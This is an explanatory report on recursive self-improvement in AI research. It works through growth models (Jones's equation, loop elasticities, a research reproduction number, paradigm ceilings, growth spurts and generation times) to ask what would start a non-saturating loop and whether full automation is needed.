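# Non-saturating recursive self-improvement in AI research: what it would take to start, and whether full automation is needed

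## What self-improvement without saturation means

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which are then better at building AI systems. Humans may still take part. If outside inputs such as human labour and computing power stay fixed, the process saturates when its gains shrink from round to round so that total capability approaches a ceiling. AI companies already run parts of this loop, and researchers disagree about whether the process will level off, continue at a steady pace or speed up.

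The idea is much older than today's AI systems. The mathematician I. J. Good (1966), in a paper that later writers usually date to 1965, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design even better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

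Good started with a machine that was already better than people at everything. Developers instead brought AI into the loop by handing over particular jobs, one after another, and keeping the rest for themselves.

### How developers build a model

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, thousands of chips adjust the weights over weeks or months so that the network gets better at predicting the next fragment of text in a vast collection of documents.

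Pretraining gives a model broad knowledge but little ability to complete long tasks. Developers add that ability with further training, mainly reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems or programming exercises, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *Sparks of RSI?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called RLVR the only method that currently trains a wide variety of deep skills into language models. But RLVR has nothing to reward when no program can check the answer, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical paper from the research organisation Forethought, treats a plateau on such tasks as a real possibility.

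A trained model on its own produces output only when someone sends it an input. A harness turns it into an agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines the harness as everything around the model: the standing instructions, the tools it can call, its memory, the code that coordinates these, and the rules for stopping. All of this is text and code, so an agent can edit its own harness without changing the model's weights.

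Every step depends on an evaluator that scores the proposed change, which can be a test suite, a proof checker, a benchmark, another model or a person. A proof checker is much more reliable than a model acting as judge, because it accepts only valid proofs, while the model may reward an answer that merely looks right. Chen and colleagues found that a reliable evaluator was the bottleneck in every branch of the literature they surveyed. Training a model on its own output works in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result, but works less well where no program can.

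Researchers improve the training recipe through experiments. They propose a change, try it on a small model, compare the scores and scale up what worked. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes this as painstaking work that involves adjusting settings and running thousands of tests. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, divides the work into engineering and research. Engineering covers writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training, while research covers deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next.

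AI can feed back into all of this by making pretraining cheaper, preparing RLVR tasks, rewriting a harness, running experiments and grading the results, and helping to design chips. Writing code is the most direct way for it to do so because, as Clark (2026) notes in *Automating AI Research*, AI systems are software, and software is made of code. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, though Favaro and Clark still found it much weaker at choosing goals. Nesov expects routine work of this kind to be the nearest route to RSI, because agents that can apply RLVR to new models could train skills that existing models lack.

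The loops differ greatly in generation time, the time from an AI system to the successor it helped build. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* puts this at seconds for a better harness, months for better pretraining and decades for a new generation of chip-making technology.

### Four paths with outside inputs fixed

AI capability has grown quickly for years, but companies have also kept adding staff and chips, so we can't tell from the growth alone how much comes from AI systems improving their successors. Suppose a company stopped hiring and buying chips but let its AI systems continue this work. Capability could then follow any of four paths. The invented numbers below could represent algorithmic efficiency, which is the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability. They start at 100, and each round of improvement takes the same amount of time.

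| Path | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approaches a ceiling (here 220) | 100 | 160 | 190 | 205 | 213 | 216 |
| Slows for ever, no ceiling | 100 | 160 | 190 | 210 | 225 | 237 |
| Grows at a steady exponential rate | 100 | 160 | 256 | 410 | 655 | 1,049 |
| Accelerates | 100 | 160 | 272 | 490 | 930 | 1,860 |

On the path with a ceiling, each gain is half the one before: 60, 30, 15 and so on. On the slowing path, each gain is 60 divided by the round number: 60, 30, 20, 15 and so on. These gains also shrink, but their sum has no upper limit. The exponential path adds 60% every round. On the accelerating path, the growth rate rises from 60% in the first round to 100% in the fifth.

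Only the path with a ceiling saturates in the strict sense, and only the accelerating path shows self-sustaining acceleration, in which the growth rate rises with the level reached while no outside input grows. The two paths in between cause much of the confusion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls all growth with a falling rate "fizzling out", which covers both the loop that stops at 220 and the loop that never stops. The "compounding" gains that Favaro and Clark foresee in one of their scenarios could mean either steady exponential growth or acceleration.

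Early on, it is hard to tell a path that will hit a ceiling from one that will only slow down. In the table, the two are identical for two rounds and only about a tenth apart after five. By round 100, the slowing path would be at about 411, far above the other path's ceiling. But it would need about 1.8 million rounds to reach 1,000, which the exponential path passes in round five. A loop can therefore avoid saturation and still be of no practical use.

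A real loop can also shift from one growth pattern to another. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a plausible sequence: exponential growth at the pace of human research, acceleration as AI shortens the generation time, much faster exponential growth, and finally a plateau. Any physical process probably reaches a limit eventually, so the practical question is whether that limit is just above present systems or many orders of magnitude higher. If generation times shrink, a loop with steady growth per generation may be accelerating when measured per month.

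The apparent shape of progress also depends on how it is measured. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo rating scale, but Elo is logarithmic, so the same history looks exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. A logarithmic scale cannot put a ceiling on unbounded growth, but a percentage score can, because it stops at 100. When Favaro and Clark call a benchmark "saturated", they mean that models now score close to the maximum, so the test can register little further improvement, though the models may still be able to improve a lot.

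### Competing definitions

Whether RSI has already begun depends on the definition. The loosest definition covers any technology that contributes to its own improvement. Cunningham and colleagues observe that this would include almost every technology in human history; a smith, for example, uses a hammer to forge a better hammer. Researchers at METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, list Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk among those who apply the term whenever a model's capabilities help improve models.

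Wu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in another survey titled *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, set a slightly stricter standard, under which gains must strengthen the system's capacity to produce further gains. Repeated optimisation alone does not qualify. For example, a model that polishes one essay ten times has improved itself only if it becomes a better editor.

Favaro and Clark reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and they write that no such system exists yet. Elsewhere, Clark sets this "maximalist" version beside a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI companies merely begins to compound (quoted in Cunningham, 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

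Cunningham and colleagues avoid RSI as a technical term and ask about growth instead. Self-sustaining acceleration, as they define it, can occur while people are still doing some of the work, as long as the number of people doesn't have to rise. METR's researchers consider Nathan Lambert's view similar, since Lambert reserves RSI for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects, Lambert accepts that self-improvement is real but denies that it leads to a fast takeoff.

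Nesov argues that improvement should count as RSI only if it is unbounded, meaning that its steps eventually lead far beyond modern civilisation. This is looser than the mathematical sense of "unbounded", because a process with a sufficiently high ceiling would qualify. Another participant in the discussion objected that one should prepare for a wildfire while there are only sparks. Nesov replied that most sparks never start a wildfire, and that forecasting requires picking out those that could. The objection is fair as advice about precaution, but it does not help identify which of today's small loops will grow.

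Chen and colleagues' survey instead distinguishes bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed external evaluator, from open-ended RSI, which also changes the criteria or machinery of improvement. They describe bounded self-refinement as convergent, meaning that it settles down. But a fixed evaluator does not necessarily impose a low ceiling. For example, a proof checker's rules never change, but there is no limit to how hard the theorems it checks can be.

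Some ordinary cases meet one of these definitions but not another. A company whose AI does all the research, with smaller and smaller gains, would meet Favaro and Clark's definition but fail the test of acceleration. The reverse would be true if people chose every research direction and progress still sped up by itself. "Intelligence explosion" also has more than one meaning. Cunningham and colleagues use it to mean that capability goes to infinity in finite time, whereas other writers mean only very fast, accelerating growth, which need not ever reach infinity. The broad sense of RSI, with people in or out of the loop, has the clear advantage of leaving open whether self-improvement needs full automation, which a narrower definition would settle in advance.

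### What starts the loop, and whether it needs full automation

Two questions remain. The first is what would start a loop of self-improvement that keeps going with outside inputs fixed. It might be a more capable model, an evaluator that works where no answer key exists, or a training scheme designed for the purpose. The second is whether such a loop requires full automation of AI research, meaning AI that can do every task of human AI researchers at least as well and at no greater cost. This definition concerns what AI can do, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that companies might still employ researchers after AI reaches that level, because of regulation or slow adoption.

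The second question has two parts. Full automation is sufficient if it always sets off self-sustaining acceleration, and necessary if nothing short of it can. For example, a night of heavy rain is sufficient to wet a lawn, but it isn't necessary, because a sprinkler would also work. Water is necessary, but having water in the pipe isn't sufficient, because somebody has to open the tap.

Good's "unquestionably" implies that machines able to design better machines are enough to cause an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues reject this because the explosion may not happen if each new idea is harder to find than the last, or if the loop runs short of something the machines cannot supply, such as computing power.

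Favaro and Clark argue that full automation may not matter much. Even if Claude never learned to choose good research directions, people could concentrate on that small share of the work and leave the rest to Claude, and they expect compounding acceleration to follow. At their own company, however, Claude now produces so much code that human review has become a new bottleneck. A team that steers ten times as much work as before has gained a great deal, but a one-time gain does not keep progress accelerating. For that, each generation of models has to speed the team up enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement.

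## Growth models: when improvement starts to sustain itself

Several recent models of RSI start from a long-standing equation in economics that describes the balance between research effort and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

### Jones's equation

Earlier theories of economic growth predicted that an economy with more researchers would grow faster. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that this did not fit the record of industrialised countries and proposed a modified model. Its central equation is

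Ȧ = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Jones used A for the technology of a whole economy, but models of RSI usually use it for algorithmic efficiency. Ȧ is how fast A is rising at a given moment, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The result depends on the two exponents, λ and β.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. In practice, some researchers work on the same ideas and all spend time coordinating, so λ is usually below 1. With λ = 0.6, doubling the staff speeds up progress by only about 52%, because 2^0.6 is about 1.52.

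The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β were 0, a fixed staff would improve efficiency by the same percentage every year for ever. When β is positive, the percentage shrinks as efficiency rises. Dividing both sides of the equation by A makes this visible:

growth rate of A = δ L^λ A^(−β)

With human labour fixed, A is the only term on the right that changes, and its exponent is negative, so the growth rate falls as A rises. With β = 0.5, every doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by 29%. Efficiency still rises without limit, and in this case it eventually grows roughly with the square of the time elapsed.

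For efficiency to grow at a steady rate, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, so research labour growing by 1% a year can sustain efficiency growth of λ/β per cent a year. This ratio is the returns to research, r. As long as effort has been growing steadily, r is also the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Jones applied this result to whole economies and concluded that their long-run growth rate depends on things such as how fast the population grows.

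### When AI supplies all the labour

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers of a given ability, provided that models become cheaper to run as well as cheaper to train. Research labour is then L = C·A, where C is the computing power available for research. With C fixed, the equation becomes

Ȧ = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

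and, after dividing by A again,

growth rate of A = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

Efficiency now has two opposite effects on its own growth. It supplies more researchers, with strength λ, and it uses up ideas, with strength β. The growth rate rises with A exactly when λ is greater than β, or equivalently when r is greater than 1. If λ and β are equal, growth is exponential, and if β is greater, growth slows.

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) illustrates the threshold with a system that turns 200 units of input into 20 units of output and reinvests a tenth of the output. Its inputs grow by 2 units, or 1%. Once the inputs have doubled to 400, the system needs 40 units of output to keep growing at 1%. If it produces 80 instead, growth rises to 2%, and if 800 units of input yield 320 of output, growth rises to 4%. Each doubling of inputs doubles output twice,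 so r is 2. The note also gives a real example from human history. The world's population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next four doublings took roughly 660, 140, 60 and 40 years, because more people produced more farming ideas as well as more farm labour.

Two invented cases show how much small differences in r matter. In the first, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, so r = 1.2 and the exponent λ − β is 0.1. Each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by about 7%, so each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before. Because the times keep shrinking by the same proportion, infinitely many doublings take only about 15 times as long as the first. If the first doubling took a year, efficiency in the model would go to infinity in about 15 years.

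In the second case β is 0.75, so r = 0.8 and the exponent is −0.15. Each doubling of efficiency lowers the growth rate by about 10%, so each doubling takes longer than the last. The table gives the years needed to multiply efficiency by various amounts, with the first doubling set to one year in every row.

| Who does the research | 2 times | 32 times | About 1,000 times | About 1 million times |
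|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed human staff, β = 0.75 | 1 | 18 | 264 | 48,000 |
| Fixed human staff, β = 0.5 | 1 | 11 | 75 | 2,500 |
| AI, r = 0.8 (β = 0.75) | 1 | 6.2 | 17 | 64 |
| AI, r = 1 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| AI, r = 1.2 (β = 0.5) | 1 | 4.4 | 7.5 | 11 |

Even the loop with r = 0.8 has no ceiling. It slows down, but it reaches a thousandfold gain in 17 years, while a fixed human staff working on equally hard problems would need 264 years. A loop that cannot sustain its own acceleration can still transform the field, at least if nothing outside the model stops it. Historical data do not settle whether the real r is above 1.

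The infinity in the last row is not a literal prediction. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* says that people who use such models expect them to stop matching reality before that point. The paper adds that A measures efficiency in this derivation, so the amount of AI labour explodes without any machine necessarily becoming more intelligent. It treats the result as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent whenever that was more productive.

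### Multiplying along loops and adding them up

The assumption that L = C·A combines several steps. Better algorithms have to produce a more capable model, and that model has to speed up research. Cunningham and colleagues treat these steps separately and give a condition that does not depend on Jones's equation.

They measure each step in a feedback loop by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1% and everything else stays the same. The loop's strength is the product of these elasticities. If a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.5%, and a 1% gain in capability speeds up algorithmic improvement by 0.8%, the loop has a strength of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Because the elasticities are multiplied, one weak step weakens the whole loop, however strong the others are.

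They then add the loops together. Their baseline model has two:

- Existing efficiency affects the search for further efficiency directly. In Jones's equation this loop has a strength of 1 − β.
- Efficiency raises capability, and capability speeds up the search. Cunningham and colleagues call this the core feedback loop.

Efficiency growth can accelerate on its own only if the contributions of the direct and core loops add up to more than one. With r = 1.2, the direct loop contributes 0.5 and the core loop 0.6, for a total of 1.1. With r = 0.8, the direct loop contributes only 0.25, so the total is 0.85.

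The threshold is one because a growth rate is the speed of improvement divided by the current level of efficiency. When efficiency rises by 1%, the speed of improvement also has to rise by 1% to keep the growth rate constant. If it rises by more than that, growth accelerates.

Cunningham and colleagues also rewrite the condition as a product of three terms that researchers could try to measure separately: the returns to research, the response of research effort to capability, and the response of capability to efficiency. The first term is r. When AI does all the research and every efficiency gain becomes an equal gain in labour, the other two multiply to one, and the condition reduces to r > 1. If a 1% gain in efficiency produced only 0.7% more research effort, r would have to exceed 1.43. Any people still in the loop change the second term. Cunningham and colleagues estimate, from a very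 rough calibration, that the loop is still below the threshold but getting stronger.

### Loops through revenue, chips and data

So far we have assumed that computing power is fixed. But a more capable model can earn more money, which pays for more chips and data to improve it further. Cunningham and colleagues let output in this loop represent either the whole economy or one company's revenue, and they consider it self-evident that the loop through company revenue is already operating.

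The extra money can buy training chips and better data, which make the next model more capable. It can also buy chips for running experiments and AI researchers, which speed up the search for better algorithms. The first use can create a loop even without better algorithms, since capability can raise revenue, revenue can buy training chips, and those chips can raise capability again.

The case with r = 0.8 shows how such loops can add up. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a 1% gain in capability raises revenue by 0.2%, that spending on chips and data grows in proportion to revenue, and that 1% more training chips and data raise capability by 0.5%. This loop adds 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Chips that run AI researchers speed up research with strength λ = 0.6. They add 0.2 × 0.6 / 0.75 = 0.16, where dividing by β = 0.75 allows for ideas getting harder to find. The total is 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.16 =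 1.06, just over the threshold, though no single loop reaches it alone.

This changes what counts as an outside input. Chips bought with AI revenue are part of the loop, but chips bought with investors' money are an outside input unless the investors are paying because models have improved. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies fund their spending largely from outside investment, so growth in their computing power does not by itself show that the revenue loop is strong.

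In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model the general case, an economy with a network of research sectors in which research and automation in one sector make research in others more productive. Better software might help engineers design chips, for example, and better chips would then speed up work on software. When several such quantities accumulate at once, a sum over one loop is not enough to determine whether growth accelerates. Instead, growth accelerates when the matrix of all the elasticities has a dominant eigenvalue above one. This eigenvalue measures how strongly the whole network feeds back on itself.

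The technological loops between sectors and the economic loop through investment must together overcome diminishing returns to ideas. Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and only 5% of the work in other sectors automated, their model reached a singularity, meaning infinite output in finite time, within six years. The result held despite bottlenecks if the remaining tasks were automated fast enough. That condition is important because sceptics expect those tasks to be automated slowly.

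Forethought divides the technological side into three loops: better software, better chip designs and manufacturing methods, and the production of more chips. It estimates r for each loop and adds the values. The chip-production loop needs robots as well as AI. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so r for this loop starts at about 1, and any improvement in robot technology raises it. The note puts the probability of acceleration at roughly 50% for software alone, 75% for software and chip technology together, and 90% for all three, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles. Forethought calls the note rough, and the figures are judgements rather than model outputs.

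Trammell and Korinek reached a compatible view in their review of the economics of transformative AI. They found that fully automating production would raise economic growth dramatically under a wide range of assumptions, while automating research would speed up the transformation but might not cause it on its own.

The wider loops make acceleration easier, but their generation times are longer. Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loops out of their calibration partly for this reason. An acceleration that depends on chip factories would therefore look very different from month to month than one that runs on software alone.

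### A reproduction number for AI research

Epidemiologists judge whether an outbreak will spread by its reproduction number, the average number of people whom each infected person infects. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar number for a developer's research system, which includes its people, chips and procedures as well as its models:

reproduction number = χa/σ

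The recursive gain, a, is how strongly an increase in AI research capability would raise later research productivity if nothing got in the way. The fraction of this gain that survives the development pipeline and reaches a successor system is χ (chi). The frontier hardness, σ (sigma), is how quickly further improvement becomes more difficult as capability rises. If their combined value is above one, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles, and if it is below one, the effects of that improvement fade.

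This is closely related to the threshold in the Jones model. If one measures capability by the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency and every gain survives, the recursive gain is λ, the frontier hardness is β, and the reproduction number is λ/β, which equals r. Burtsev notes that Cunningham and colleagues independently arrived at a closely related condition.

The new formula adds the surviving fraction, the share of potential gains that reach the next model. An AI system may propose a good change to a training method, but the change won't improve the next model if nobody has time to review it, no chips are free to test it, or the evaluation wrongly rejects it. With r = 1.2, a developer that loses more than a sixth of its potential gains in these ways falls below the threshold. The fraction may also fall as output rises, for example if human review becomes a bottleneck, as it has at Anthropic.

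The surviving fraction can be high even when people stay closely involved, as long as they evaluate and integrate AI contributions efficiently. A fully autonomous system can still waste most of its effort if its outputs keep failing their tests. Two developers with equally capable models may therefore be on opposite sides of the threshold. Burtsev concludes that self-amplification need not begin at any particular level of AI capability.

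### Why speed does not reveal the threshold

Large inputs can produce rapid progress without self-amplification. In the Jones model, computing power C and researcher productivity δ both multiply the growth rate, but neither appears in the condition λ > β. Suppose the company with r = 0.8 doubles its chips once. Its growth rate jumps by about 52%, which from outside might look like the start of an explosion. But the rate then resumes falling by 10% each time efficiency doubles, and after four doublings it is back to its level before the purchase. The company stays ahead of where it would have been without the new chips, but its acceleration does not sustain itself.

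A laboratory can also be above the threshold and still improve slowly. Two otherwise identical laboratories with r = 1.2 would both be above it, even if one had only a tenth of the other's chips and so improved at about a quarter of the speed.

Crossing the threshold doesn't change growth abruptly either. Suppose two loops have β = 0.5 and take a year to double their efficiency for the first time, but one has r = 0.95 and the other r = 1.05. The loop below the threshold needs about 10.8 years to reach a thousandfold gain, and the loop above it needs about 9.3. The second loop's growth rate rises by only 19% over that whole period. Estimates of algorithmic progress across the whole training process, collected by Cunningham and colleagues, range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year, so a 19% change could easily be too small to detect given that uncertainty.

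Burtsev reaches the same conclusion by following a small disturbance through the model. Its growth rate passes smoothly through zero as the reproduction number passes one, so just above the threshold the disturbance grows extremely slowly. Growth is slower still because an improvement takes time to return in a successor system.

Burtsev's simulations also show that feedback can speed up progress even if it never reaches the threshold. They use two arbitrary capability milestones and limit how far capability can rise. Without feedback, the system reaches the milestones after 24 and 96 years. With weak feedback, whose reproduction number never reaches one, it reaches them after about 21 and 74 years. With stronger feedback, it takes about 13 and 25 years, although the reproduction number is only slightly above one and falls back below it before the first milestone. Burtsev chose the parameters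 to illustrate different kinds of behaviour, so the dates are not forecasts. But in the simulations, a brief and barely detectable period above the threshold can be part of a large change in timing.

A graph of benchmark scores alone is therefore not enough to identify the threshold. Burtsev recommends measuring whether each gain in AI research capability is becoming more effective at producing the next one. This requires estimating each part of the loop over several development cycles, and most of these parts have not been measured directly.

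### One scale for capability

All these models represent AI's ability to do research as one number. A single number is reasonable for efficiency, because computing power has natural units, and an algorithm that needs half as much of it is twice as efficient. Intelligence has no such units, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* distinguishes two difficulties in measuring it. Researchers disagree about what intelligence is, and even if they agreed on how to rank AI systems by intelligence, they would still have to decide how far apart to place them.

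The elasticity condition partly avoids the second difficulty, because capability is only an intermediate step between efficiency and faster research. If you replace a capability score with its square, the elasticity of capability to efficiency doubles, but the elasticity of research to capability halves. Their product stays the same, and so does the condition for accelerating efficiency. A claim that capability itself is accelerating does depend on the choice of scale, as with chess ratings.

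Some scales can even go to infinity without much happening. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of a system's mean time between failures, which becomes infinite once the system stops making mistakes on a given type of task. Measured as reliability, the same change is a rise to 100%. The paper says METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks an AI system can complete, is somewhat similar. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on tasks like those in the test, but the system might still learn slowly or lack creativity.

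Burtsev's scale measures how much cheaper it becomes to complete a fixed set of tasks to a given standard. Burtsev calls this a local coordinate for research capability, not a universal measure of intelligence. The same AI systems could appear to improve at a different rate on a different set of tasks.

The first difficulty, that one number has to cover many different abilities, is harder to avoid. Cunningham and colleagues therefore also consider a version with narrow capability, which helps to improve algorithms, and broad capability, which produces economic value. Only narrow capability appears in the condition for accelerating efficiency, so AI could get better and better at optimising training code, and speed up its own progress at that task, while its usefulness elsewhere grew at an ordinary pace. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, because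 algorithms are among the things a computer can test with few resources. Narrow progress could still improve other abilities, for instance if a narrow system discovered a method that let models learn new tasks from far fewer examples.

How far one can trust the models depends on two further assumptions. One is that AI labour behaves like human labour. Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and experiments into a single quantity of research effort, so that they can infer the effect of more AI from the past effect of more people and chips. But a million copies of one model might duplicate each other's work more than a million people would, or they might coordinate much better. In either case, λ for AI would differ from λ for humans.

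The other assumption is that the speed of improvement depends on a fixed power of A, as it does in the Jones model. Under that assumption, a rising growth rate always leads to infinity in finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that under other equations the growth rate can keep rising without this happening. If monthly growth went from 10% to 20% to 30% and continued in the same way, capability would still be finite at every date. So even if we reliably found that growth was accelerating, we would not know which kind of acceleration it was. The exponents may also change along the way, as Cunningham and colleagues expect they probably will, and a loop that was above the threshold for a while could then fall back below it.

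## Growth models: why improvement that has started may stop

Nothing in Jones's equation can stop improvement, even when r is below 1, so anyone who expects the loop to saturate has to add something to the model. Some additions limit how good AI can get, while others limit only how fast it improves or which of its abilities improve.

A ceiling on growth can be hard to detect until growth comes close to it. In ordinary exponential growth, the speed of improvement is kA, where k is a constant. Subtracting kA²/K from this speed produces an S-curve that levels off at K. If K is one million, the subtracted term reduces the speed by only 0.1% when A is 1,000, but by half when A is 500,000. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth faster than exponential can level off in the same way, so even when an accelerating curve fits the data well, we can infer little about where growth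 will level off.

### When a research paradigm runs out

Burtsev adds a frontier beyond which a given research paradigm, such as one family of network designs and training methods, cannot raise capability. As capability approaches this frontier, the hardness of each further step grows without limit, while the recursive gain stays finite. The reproduction number is the surviving gain divided by the hardness, so it falls towards zero, however high it was before.

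The table applies Burtsev's formula, with present capability set to 0 and the frontier to 1. The share of gains that survives the development pipeline rises with capability. The last two columns differ only in the recursive gain.

| Capability | Share of gains that survives | Reproduction number, gain of 3 | Reproduction number, gain of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 3.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 1.06 | 5.3 |
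| 0.3 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 3.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.75 |

With a gain of 3, the loop is above the threshold only between about 11% and 30% of the way to the frontier. With a gain of 15, it stays above the threshold until about 87%. In Burtsev's simulations, the stronger loop reaches the capability milestone of 0.5 after 4.5 years and that of 0.8 after 4.95 years, compared with 24 and 96 years without feedback. It then slows down below the same frontier, because stronger feedback does not raise the frontier.

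A new paradigm could move the frontier. If a breakthrough shifted it from 1 to 2 when capability stood at 0.5, the room for improvement would triple, and the weaker loop's reproduction number would rise from 0.74 to about 2.2. Burtsev therefore expects that progress could come in several episodes, and warns against mistaking the end of one for a final ceiling. In the model, however, the breakthrough comes from outside. The model has no equation for whether AI systems that are good at exploiting a paradigm can also find its replacement. If the loop repeatedly stopped until people found the next paradigm, it would not be sustaining itself.

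### Growth spurts

The loop can also weaken because AI improves only part of the development process. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", a period of self-sustaining acceleration that ends without any change in outside inputs. In their example, training requires two processes whose computing costs add up. If the efficiencies of the two processes are A₁ and A₂, then overall efficiency A is given by

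1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Here is what happens if A₁ stays at 1 and AI improves only A₂.

| A₂ | Overall efficiency A | Rise in A when A₂ rises by 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.09% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.001% |

A hundredfold improvement in the second process does not quite double overall efficiency. Each process uses half of the computing power at first, but after the improvement the first accounts for nearly all the computing power used. The last column shows one of the elasticities that are multiplied together to give the strength of the loop. When it falls from 0.5 to 0.01, the loop loses almost all its strength, even if AI remains just as good at research.

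Progress need not stop entirely at that point. If people keep improving the first process, overall efficiency eventually grows at roughly the pace of their improvements. The acceleration resumes only if AI starts improving the bottleneck too.

Some processes also have a natural limit that leaves little room for improvement. A kernel is a small program that performs a basic operation on a chip, such as multiplying matrices. If a kernel already runs at 50% efficiency, no amount of research can make it more than twice as efficient. Other algorithms have had much more room for improvement. Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match the language model GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

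AI is expected to help most where checking a result takes few resources, for example in making a finished model run faster, and less where it takes many, as with new network designs. Kernels are easy to test, so AI can improve them quickly, but soon there is little left to improve. An agent that keeps rewriting its own harness may face a similar limit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* predicts that such a loop will produce some gains but is very unlikely to take off while the underlying model stays the same. Early loops are therefore likely to produce short bursts of progress, and a burst in one part of the process is weak evidence that the whole process is accelerating.

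### The time each loop takes

Even with unlimited room for improvement, a loop's generation time limits how fast it can go. The growth models' equations leave out this limit because they treat every gain as immediately producing further gains. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* instead counts separate trips round the loop.

How often gains feed back makes a large difference. Suppose the speed of improvement equals A², with A starting at 1 and time measured in years. If gains feed back continuously, A reaches infinity after one year. If they feed back once a year, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, in the fifth year, about 3.3 million. This is far faster than exponential growth, but A is still finite at every date.

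Ord proves that capability goes to infinity in finite time if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times of all the loops add up to a finite total.
- The gains from all the loops add up to infinity.

The first condition is necessary because each loop adds a finite amount, so the process can reach infinity by some date only if it completes infinitely many loops before then. The second is necessary because infinitely many gains can have a finite sum. For example, 60 + 30 + 15 and so on, halving each time, add up to 120.

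The next table shows how many years it takes to complete a given number of loops when the first takes one year.

| Loops completed | Every loop takes a year | The nth loop takes 1/n years | Each loop takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.3 | 1.94 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.998 |
| 1 million | 1 million | 14.4 | just under 2 |
| Infinitely many | never | never | 2 |

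If the nth loop takes 1/n years, the loops become arbitrarily short, but only finitely many fit before any given date, with about 12,000 in the first ten years. If each of these loops doubles capability, growth is far faster than exponential, but capability is still finite at every date. If the first loop takes one year and each later loop takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into two years.

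Meeting one condition cannot make up for failing the other. If each loop took half as long as the last, capability would go to infinity in finite time even if the nth loop added only 1/n to it. If the nth loop took 1/n units of time, no finite gain per loop would be large enough to do this. Ord illustrates the halving case with a toy model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, in which AI researchers work on faster computers and then run on them. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the second one year and the third half a year, and in the model speed becomes infinite by the end of the fourth year.

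Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops take only seconds, but they cover a tiny part of what makes AI better at research, and the others need some minimum time to make an improvement. With this floor on generation times, a period of accelerating growth would end in steady exponential growth. Suppose each loop doubles capability, the first takes 12 months, and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. Without a floor, capability would go to infinity after ten years. With a floor of one month, the acceleration would end after about 9.2 years, when capability had risen about 17 million-fold. Capability would then double every month until it approached some other limit.

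Steady growth of that kind would hardly feel like a slowdown. Ord makes the same point with a much milder case. If AI made research ten times faster, each year would bring as much progress as a decade does at the human pace, even though the shape of the growth curve would not change.

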